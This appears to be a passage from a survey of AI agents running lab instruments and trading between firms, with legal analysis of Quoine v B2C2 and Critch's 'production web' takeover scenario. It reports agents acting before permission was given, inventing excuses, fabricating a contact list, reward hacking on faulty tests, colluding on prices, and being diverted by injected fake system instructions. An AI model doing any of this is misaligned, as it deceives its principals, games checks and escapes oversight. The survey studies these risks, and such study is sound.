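The second figure depends heavily on help from ordinary software. The researchers marked out safety zones around people and hazards and gave the model a list of only the positions outside them. With this list, one model placed the robots acceptably in nine of ten fire tests on a flat map. When the list included every position, it succeeded in only one of ten and often sent robots too close to the fire.

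Munguia-Galeano and colleagues say the system is not ready for full-scale use and should supplement fire alarms rather than replace them. The models took roughly three to ten seconds to interpret an image. That is fast enough to find someone lying on the floor, but a solvent fire could spread before the robots got out of the way.

### An agent that can only ask

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto that gave a current AI agent limited control of a real instrument. The agent studied 28 small reaction samples on one plate to find which oxidizing chemical produced the most of an organic dye.

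The reaction was already known, which made the agent's interpretations easier to check. People prepared the samples, approved the limits and switched on the agent's access. The agent chose the order of measurements and interpreted the results. In the team's later simulated runs, the agent ran on Claude Opus 5.

The agent could not command the instrument directly. It sent requests to separate software, which checked whether a researcher had enabled it, whether the measurement was within the approved limits and whether the instrument was free. These checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Most involved routine conflicts, such as a sample already in the queue, but in one more important case the agent tried to start a measurement before a researcher had given it permission. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which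 the agent submitted 13 samples.

The team also checked the agent's readings in ways that the A-Lab's had not been checked. Three chemists reviewed its identification of the dye, and the team made a reference sample of the compound and confirmed that it gave the same signals. The agent itself flagged two samples that had probably not reached the instrument properly. Where an impurity's signal overlapped with the dye's, the agent reported only an upper limit for the amount of dye.

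However, the approval step could be bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went straight into the underlying record without a new approval. Nothing went wrong, and a person had asked for the change, but PocketOS lost its database through a similar gap. Railway had safeguards for deletions made on its website but not for those that arrived by another route.

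Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop. Their checks cover only whether a request is authorized and the instrument is available, not whether the chemistry is dangerous. This gap mattered little while the agent was measuring samples that people had already prepared, but it would matter much more if the agent could order new reactions, which the team plans as a next step.

### Remote laboratories and misuse

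Some laboratories accept experiments over the internet and carry them out with their own equipment. This gives researchers access to instruments they could not afford, but the person who designs an experiment may never meet the people who run the facility. A customer could conceal a harmful purpose, or an intruder could send commands in a customer's name.

These risks call for different controls. *Safe-SDL* describes how Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial remote laboratory, verifies users' identities, encrypts messages and checks commands against the experiments it has authorized. These measures make it harder for an intruder to get in. The A-Lab more simply keeps its instruments on an isolated network, with only the control computer connected to the internet.

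A legitimate account can still submit a harmful request, so the content of orders needs screening too. ChemCrow, a language-model system for chemistry, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and blocks prohibited ones before it plans an experiment. Lists are easy to apply consistently, but they cover only what someone has thought to include, so unusual orders still need an expert's judgment. The people at risk from a harmful order may have no connection with the customer or the laboratory.

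## AI agents of different companies dealing with one another

When two companies' AI agents settle a purchase between themselves, neither company controls both sides of the exchange. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organization Gradient Institute for the country's AI Safety Institute, sorts dealings between agents into three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents involved. Under *singular governance*, one organization runs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organizations run their own agents and follow agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet with no common authority over them.

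### One purchase order in three settings

Suppose first that the umbrella retailer owns its wholesaler, and its purchasing agent orders 1,000 umbrellas from its warehouse agent. The retailer can require an order form with separate fields for quantity, unit and delivery date, so that an empty field stops the order. It can test the two agents together, keep one log of everything they do and switch both off. If the order turns out wrong, the retailer cancels it.

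Now suppose the wholesaler is an independent company, and both firms trade through an online marketplace with common rules. The retailer can no longer read the warehouse agent's instructions or logs, or include that agent in its own tests. Switching off the purchasing agent does not stop the wholesaler from shipping. Once the wholesaler has accepted an order, the retailer can undo it only with the wholesaler's consent or a ruling in a dispute. The marketplace can make up for some of these limits by defining terms, running joint tests and giving both firms a cooling-off period before an order becomes final, but the retailer cannot introduce any of these measures alone.

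Finally, the purchasing agent may find an unknown seller offering a lower price on the open internet. There may be no agreed definitions, no cooling-off period and nobody to hear a dispute. The retailer may not know who the seller is. A good reputation score proves little, because one seller can register many identities and have them praise one another, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

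In all three settings, the retailer keeps control of its own agent and can cap its spending, restrict its tools and require a person to approve large orders. A spending cap stops the agent automatically, without anyone else's cooperation, so it is probably the most useful control for a firm whose agent deals with strangers.

### Two correct logs and a wrong delivery

The retailer's agent might enter 1,000 in the quantity field to order single umbrellas, while the wholesaler's agent reads the field as cartons of ten and sends 10,000. A shared order form does not prevent this, because both systems accept 1,000 as a valid number. Reid and colleagues call the cause *semantic divergence* and give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of words that two firms' systems may interpret differently.

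The retailer's log has a confirmed order for 1,000 umbrellas, and the wholesaler's has 1,000 cartons shipped on time, so each firm's agent appears to have done its job. To find the fault, someone has to compare the two logs, but the firms may use different formats and different names for the same agents. Neither firm has to show its log to the other, and either could alter its own once a dispute begins. If the wholesaler's agent hired a trucking company's agent, someone has to find that company's log too.

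Two agents that trade by private message leave no central record like the one that let US regulators reconstruct the 2010 flash crash. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system for agents and a joint log in which each firm cryptographically signs its own entries. The signatures would stop a firm from quietly changing an entry later, but they would not prove that the entry was true. Even a complete log may not show who is at fault, because harm sometimes comes from several actions that were each reasonable.

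An agent can also commit its firm to a deal that the firm no longer wants. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have set aside stock or hired subcontractors, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute procedure. Whether the deal binds the buyer is a question of contract law. The agent would have avoided the purchase if it had checked the limit again just before committing.

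### How much of this trade exists

No one seems to have published a figure for trade between different firms' language-model agents, and the available evidence suggests there is very little. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Most of these companies used agents either for internal work that people or tests could check, or for narrow tasks such as answering customers' questions. They rarely connected agents deliberately, even within one company, except in coding tools that start several helpers. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for these consultations, so they could easily have missed exceptions.

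The closest examples automate only one side of the negotiation. Pactum, a software company, supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people represent the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for companies including DHL, and the carriers' negotiators are still mostly human. Some markets are automated on both sides, but they run on older kinds of software. For example, advertising exchanges settle auctions between bidding programs in milliseconds.

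Payment systems for agents are more developed. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an AI agent complete purchases through Mastercard, but these buyers are individuals, not firms.

A firm can also enter this kind of trade without deciding to. Reid and colleagues write that an organization moves into a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but this is in tension with their own warning that a customer or supplier may attach an agent to a service built for people. A wholesaler that takes orders by email may not notice when a buyer's agent starts writing the emails.

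### Agents that take the first offer

Researchers have built artificial marketplaces because there is so little real trade to study. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated one with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid.

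An order counted as satisfactory only if it gave the customer everything she wanted. She then gained the order's value, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average and her agent paid $18, she gained $22. If she wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost the whole $18.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

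Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If purchasing agents behaved this way, a wholesaler would gain more from a faster reply than from a lower price. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A firm could also fix the problem with ordinary software that collects five quotes before showing the agent any of them.

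Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false descriptions. They claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or inserted text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest false instructions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, false instructions often diverted every payment to the business that had inserted them.

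### What a stronger agent is worth

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

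All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

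The people who did worse mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so better instructions would probably not have closed the gap in results.

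One agent also made up an excuse. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, it said it had replied slowly because it had just moved into a new home. This was harmless, but a purchasing agent that invented a reason for a late payment would be making a false statement on its firm's behalf.

These experiments bear only indirectly on trade between firms. Bansal and colleagues used simulated consumers as buyers, and in Project Deal the agents on both sides represented private individuals. A firm that buys thousands of items can compare its average prices with market data, which someone selling one bike cannot do. But the firm would have to look for the problem, because no single deal would seem unfair.

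### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also benefit their own firms at customers' expense. Suppose two wholesalers buy umbrellas for $6 and sell them for $10, and each sells 500 a week for a profit of $2,000. If one cuts its price to $9 and wins all 1,000 sales, it earns $3,000 that week. Once the other matches the cut, each earns only $1,500 a week, so the extra $1,000 is gone after two more weeks. A pricing agent that has seen its rival match every cut therefore has a good reason to keep its price high, even if the two agents never exchange a message.

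In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether pricing agents based on GPT-4 would collude without being told to. Two simulated firms set prices over many rounds. Their agents could not communicate, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. Reminding the agents that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Because the study used a model that is now old and a market closed to new sellers, it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it would be.

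Some evidence comes from a real market with older pricing software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German fuel stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

This is a particular problem for the proximity view, which relies on firms to notice faults and protect themselves. A firm whose agent keeps prices high makes more money, so it has little reason to look for a fault, and its customers pay more. Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but there may be no agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace could require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning, and could watch for prices that rise together. Neither check is conclusive. For example, prices also rise together when umbrellas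 become more expensive to make.

### How one error reaches every agent

Faults can also pass from agent to agent through messages and shared files. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, were organizing an event. Reid and colleagues describe how one of them, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet to find it. The second agent found nothing and created an empty file with a plausible name, which every agent that came across it took as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the problem.

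Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled how such errors spread. Like the branching model of malicious messages, theirs follows an error from agent to agent, but it also lets an agent drop the error later. If s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, then

s<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) × [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − βs<sub>j</sub>(t))]

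The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one affected agent passes the error to a given reader in a round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. The first term on the right accounts for agents that keep the error, and the second for agents that newly adopt it.

For groups in which agents broadcast to one another, a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025 best fit the experiments. An agent that reads messages from one affected agent then has a 37% chance of adopting the error in that round, and an agent that reads messages from three has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³). An affected agent has only a 2.5% chance of dropping the error.

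The model also provides an early warning test. An error should start to multiply if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If six agents all read one another, ρ is 5 and βρ is 1.85, far above the δ of 0.025. But the test gives no warning in machine-to-machine pipelines that form a strictly one-way chain, because ρ is then zero. Each agent can still pass the error to the next until it reaches the end. The fitted chance of passing it on was highest, at 92%, in the chain-like network.

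To measure how an error spreads between agents, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The test was harsh because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions and so carried more authority than a chance mistake would.

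In two frameworks where one supervisor directs several workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. In trade between firms, a marketplace's own agent or a large wholesaler's agent could be in the supervisor's position.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. An error corrected at step 2 had affected one round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds for an error corrected at step 6. This is weak evidence because the measure counts errors made before the correction, so it almost has to rise with delay.

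One proposed remedy is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It lets through claims that agree with confirmed facts and sends back claims that contradict those facts, along with the evidence. It marks the rest as unverified or checks them, depending on how cautious its settings are. This kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Between firms, someone would have to run the program and read every message, and a retailer and its wholesaler may not want to give anyone that access.

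### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick it up from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or accept the failure.

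When working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, where each piece was labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat wrote their own versions instead of copying the code. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

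A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to imitate. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from repeating it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, nearly always after seeing it marked as rejected. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

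Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and no work was labeled "accepted". Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

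Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between jobs might therefore remove much of the effect.

All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Purchasing agents might behave similarly, but this is a guess. If they did, suppliers' agents that saw a marketplace accept another supplier's false delivery confirmation could learn to send false confirmations too.

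### Rules lost between departments

Agents can also break a rule together while each follows its own instructions. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated office workflows and ran them 1,158 times with a range of current models. In one workflow, five agents from departments such as billing and support dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay a small amount of compensation without approval, but the company also limited the total per customer. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when under pressure to perform. They exceeded the total limit in 47 of 60 runs.

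| What had to hold | Failures in main test | Failures after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation stays within the shared limit | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Restricted data reaches only people allowed to see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |
| An email to a customer correctly states whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
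| A report does not adopt a powerful manager's false claim that a supplier caused a fault | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |

The discount error often began with a small change of wording. In one run, a finance manager said he was inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that the committee still had to decide, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved. Across all the discount runs, later steps stopped 60 of 96 errors before the customer saw them.

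To find repairs, Ma and colleagues had one AI agent trace where each failure began, a second change the workflow and a third review the change. The columns in the table are not directly comparable because the main test used ten models for each workflow and the retest used one. A new audit of the 100 repaired runs also produced 30 findings about problems the researchers had not set out to fix.

All these workflows belonged to a single company, where a firm has the most control. In the restricted-data workflow, one agent asked a specialist agent for information on someone's behalf. The specialist could check what that person had permission to see, but never did in the 90 runs. The fix attached the person's permissions to the request as it passed from agent to agent. One company's engineers can make that change on their own, but if the agents belonged to a retailer and a wholesaler, both firms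 would have to adopt it, and the wholesaler's software would have to recognize permissions that the retailer had issued.

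## Quoine v B2C2: who bears the loss when two programs trade

If two firms' programs make a deal that neither firm would have agreed to, a court may have to decide whether the deal stands. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). As far as the judges knew, nobody had asked a court before to undo contracts between trading programs on the grounds of mistake. Both sides used software that followed fixed rules, not AI.

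### Ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main *market maker*, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers have someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program used prices from other exchanges to place Quoine's orders, which accounted for about 98% of market-making trades.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an alert because the setting for such alerts was off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

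Late on April 19, the exchange had so few orders left that its software miscalculated the finances of two customers, a trading firm called Pulsar and an individual named Yu Tomita, who had both borrowed ether. The software treated them as unable to repay and bought ether for them at the best price available, without contacting them first.

The best available price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have stopped working without them, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had given it a standby price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin or just below. (The dissenting judge mentions seven, possibly because he was counting B2C2's orders.) B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange's software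 had not checked whether the customers could pay, and it sold 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had only 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine canceled the trades that day, but B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges. The problem was detected about six hours after the trades, but about a week after the Quoter Program stopped placing orders.

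B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, under which a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were based on a mistake.

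### When a mistake undoes a contract

A bad bargain is normally binding. Suppose a wholesaler means to offer umbrellas at $10 each but types $1, and a retailer orders 5,000. Under Singapore's common law, there is no valid contract if the retailer actually knew about the error. If the retailer should have known about it but didn't, the wholesaler can ask a court to cancel the contract under *equity*, a more flexible set of rules, but must show that the retailer behaved unconscionably.

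At common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract, such as the price. The judges illustrated this with an English case from 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats, thinking they were old. The seller can enforce the sale if he knows only that the buyer believes the oats are old, but not if he knows that the buyer thinks the contract *promises* old oats.

These rules depend on what the other party knew when the contract was made. On the night of April 19, nobody at B2C2 knew a contract existed. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out that if only human knowledge at that moment counted, any firm could escape the law of mistake by trading through software.

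### What the programmer knew

Four of the five judges resolved this by looking at what the programmer knew and intended. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behavior reflected what Boonen had chosen when he wrote it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the standby price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he or someone running the program learned later, up to the moment of the trade, would also count.

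B2C2 won on the facts. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. Boonen had twice lowered it, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. There was no evidence that he had considered customers who traded with borrowed money, or that he knew of Quoine's fault before the trades. His email did not help Quoine because he wrote it after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term. The programs had traded exactly as instructed, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

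Under this test, Quoine would have had a much better case if Boonen had noticed on April 18 that orders were running out and had left the software on to profit from it. But the test also favors programmers who never think about why anyone would accept a strange price over those who do. The "should have known" standard reduces this problem only slightly, because it applies only in equity, where Quoine also had to prove unconscionable conduct.

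### What any trader would have seen

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what a reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market would have thought. Other exchanges were trading normally, so she would have concluded that a price 250 times the usual one could only be an error. Boonen's email showed that he saw this too. Mance would therefore have let Quoine reverse the trades in equity. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He added that the same breakdown could happen without any carelessness, for instance if a mouse ate through the cable to the Quoter Program.

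Mance's answer seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall, but it is harder to apply to less extreme prices. If ether had traded at three times the usual rate, one reasonable trader might have suspected an error and another a sudden shortage, and the firms would not have known who was right until a court ruled. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges avoided this uncertainty by canceling trades whose prices had moved by more than a fixed percentage.

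Reversing one trade can also disturb the next. Mance said equity could protect an innocent later buyer, and noted that nobody had argued B2C2's resales prevented a reversal. Such resales would be common in a machine-to-machine pipeline, where the next program may act within seconds.

Under the majority's decision, Quoine owed B2C2 the proceeds of the trades. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had since risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The courts left the amount of damages for later and did not decide how much of the loss Quoine could pass on to Pulsar and Tomita.

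### If the program is an AI agent

The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. The trial judge had already warned that the law would have to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The developer of a language model cannot list in advance the deals an agent built on it will make, and usually works for a different company from the one using the agent.

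Suppose a wholesaler's pricing software breaks and offers umbrellas at four cents each. The retailer's agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, then orders 50,000. The model's developer knows nothing about the order, and nobody at the retailer has read the log. Under the majority's test, the wholesaler might well lose. A court could avoid this result by treating the log as the retailer's own knowledge, or by finding that a firm that never reads its logs is shutting its eyes to the obvious, which Singapore law treats as actual knowledge. Mance's test needs no such adjustment, because any umbrella buyer would recognize the error however the software worked.

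UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Countries can choose to enact this template, which covers both deterministic programs and AI. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a program's action counts as the action of whoever uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

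The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended, but UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment* explains that they left this to judges. They did include an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. Under this article, a firm cannot rely on the other side's automated action if two conditions hold:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the firm knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

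Article 8 would probably not protect the company whose purchasing agent bought servers under an old $20,000 limit after a manager had cut it to $10,000. The company had set the original limit itself, and the seller could not have known about the new one.

Whether Article 8 would have helped Quoine is less clear. Pulsar and Tomita could hardly have expected to buy ether at 10 bitcoin. Whether B2C2 "should have known" this depends on whether a court imagines, as Mance did, a reasonable person watching the trades, or one asleep while the software ran. The article also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible.

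In England, the question remains open. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in 2025. Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* reports that the Commission is concerned about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that AI causes. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* notes that the paper proposes no reforms but mentions making AI systems legally responsible in their own right as a possible future option.

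In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement expressly leaves out how AI forms contracts, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, one of the experts consulted. Its treatment of deceit, however, resembles the Singapore majority's approach. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce suggests that someone is liable for an AI system's false statements only if they either knew enough about what the system would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

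### Compensation for people, not firms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for individuals to claim against a manufacturer they have no contract with. It does not make such claims easier for firms that lose money through faulty software. The directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and "product" now includes software.

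A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

Only natural persons have this right, whereas under the EU AI Act serious harm to a company's property can still count as a reportable incident. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used *exclusively* for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a faulty heater burned a laptop that a freelancer used both privately and for work, she could claim for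 the laptop, but not for the client files on it or for the heater.

Suppose faulty software makes a warehouse robot hit a worker and start a fire. The worker can claim for his injuries under the directive, even though his employer bought the robot. The employer cannot claim under it for the burned stock. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted bookings either. The travelers who waited at rental counters could not have claimed because the directive does not cover lost time alone. Tomita is a natural person, but a similar law would not have helped him because his loss was purely financial.

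Firms can still claim under national contract and negligence law. A manufacturer that has compensated an injured person can also try to recover the money from others liable for the same damage, such as the maker of a faulty component. But if that component was software from a small company, the manufacturer may have agreed in advance not to seek repayment. Whittaker reports that in Britain, software on its own is probably not a product under the current consumer protection law, which the Law Commission plans to review.

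### Can firms look after themselves?

There is a good argument for letting firms divide losses through contracts and insurance. They can decide in advance who will pay for which failures, and charge more for taking on more risk, so the firm that can prevent a fault most cheaply has a reason to do so. Quoine controlled the passwords, the alerts, the check on customers' funds and the terms of trade, so it seems reasonable that it paid. A properly notified clause canceling trades far from the prices on other exchanges would probably have prevented years of litigation.

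Mance accepted that better terms could have solved the problem, but said the same is true of many cases where courts already give relief for mistakes. Firms write contracts to cover the failures they foresee, and Quoine had not foreseen this one.

Contracts also bind only the firms that sign them. Whittaker describes negligence as the main route to a claim where there is no contract, but English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, the usual result of a bad trade or wrong order. According to the taskforce, the developer of a general-purpose model is also unlikely to be liable for uses it could not have foreseen. A retailer that loses money because its wholesaler's supplier used a faulty agent may therefore have nobody to sue except the wholesaler, whose terms may exclude the loss.

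Insurance could cover some of what remains. But PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports the Commission's warning that legal uncertainty can make suitable insurance hard to obtain. In Quoine's case, for example, an insurer covering an exchange against bad trades would have faced a claim for about 3,000 bitcoin under the majority's rule, and probably a much smaller one under Mance's.

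## The "production web": a scenario of companies whose AI systems serve one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has imagined a *production web* in which companies run by AI trade mainly with one another and slowly use up the land, water and air that people need, although nobody designed any of the systems to do harm. The Singapore courts could trace B2C2's windfall to passwords that one company forgot to update, but this disaster has no such culprit. Critch uses the fictional story to argue that ordinary business pipelines could end in catastrophe.

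### Six steps and what each assumes

The story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) breaks down into six steps, and each depends on an assumption that could fail.

1. Software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff without them. This assumes that AI becomes good at nearly all of management, including settling quarrels.
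2. Firms that automate their decisions pull ahead, and the rest have to copy them or lose business. For this to happen, removing people must save more than their judgment is worth, and no law or agreement can hold firms back.
3. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they eventually need nothing from outside. Machines must therefore be able to do all the physical work, including repairing other machines.
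4. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors little to examine. Their products are cheap, so a competition authority that looks for harm to consumers finds none. The assumption is that regulators fall behind and never catch up.
5. Each company's software learned its goals from whatever worked in business early on, and those goals amount roughly to producing as much as possible. As the companies stop needing people's approval, less of what they do benefits people. This assumes that nobody corrected the goals while it was still easy.
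6. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until people cannot survive. By the time everyone agrees on the danger, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Governments must be unable to shut the companies down, even to prevent extinction.

If the first step had an 80% chance of happening, and each later step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have about a 26% chance of happening. Critch responds that many different stories lead to the same outcome, and he describes two more. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the other, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

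He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition has a similar effect in the production web. If one umbrella wholesaler refuses to let AI run its business, its customers move to a cheaper rival that does. Changing one company or one AI system may therefore achieve little.

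This makes the order of events less important, but all three versions still depend on machines that can do every physical job and governments that fail to act in time. Varying the story does not make either assumption more likely.

### The ascended economy

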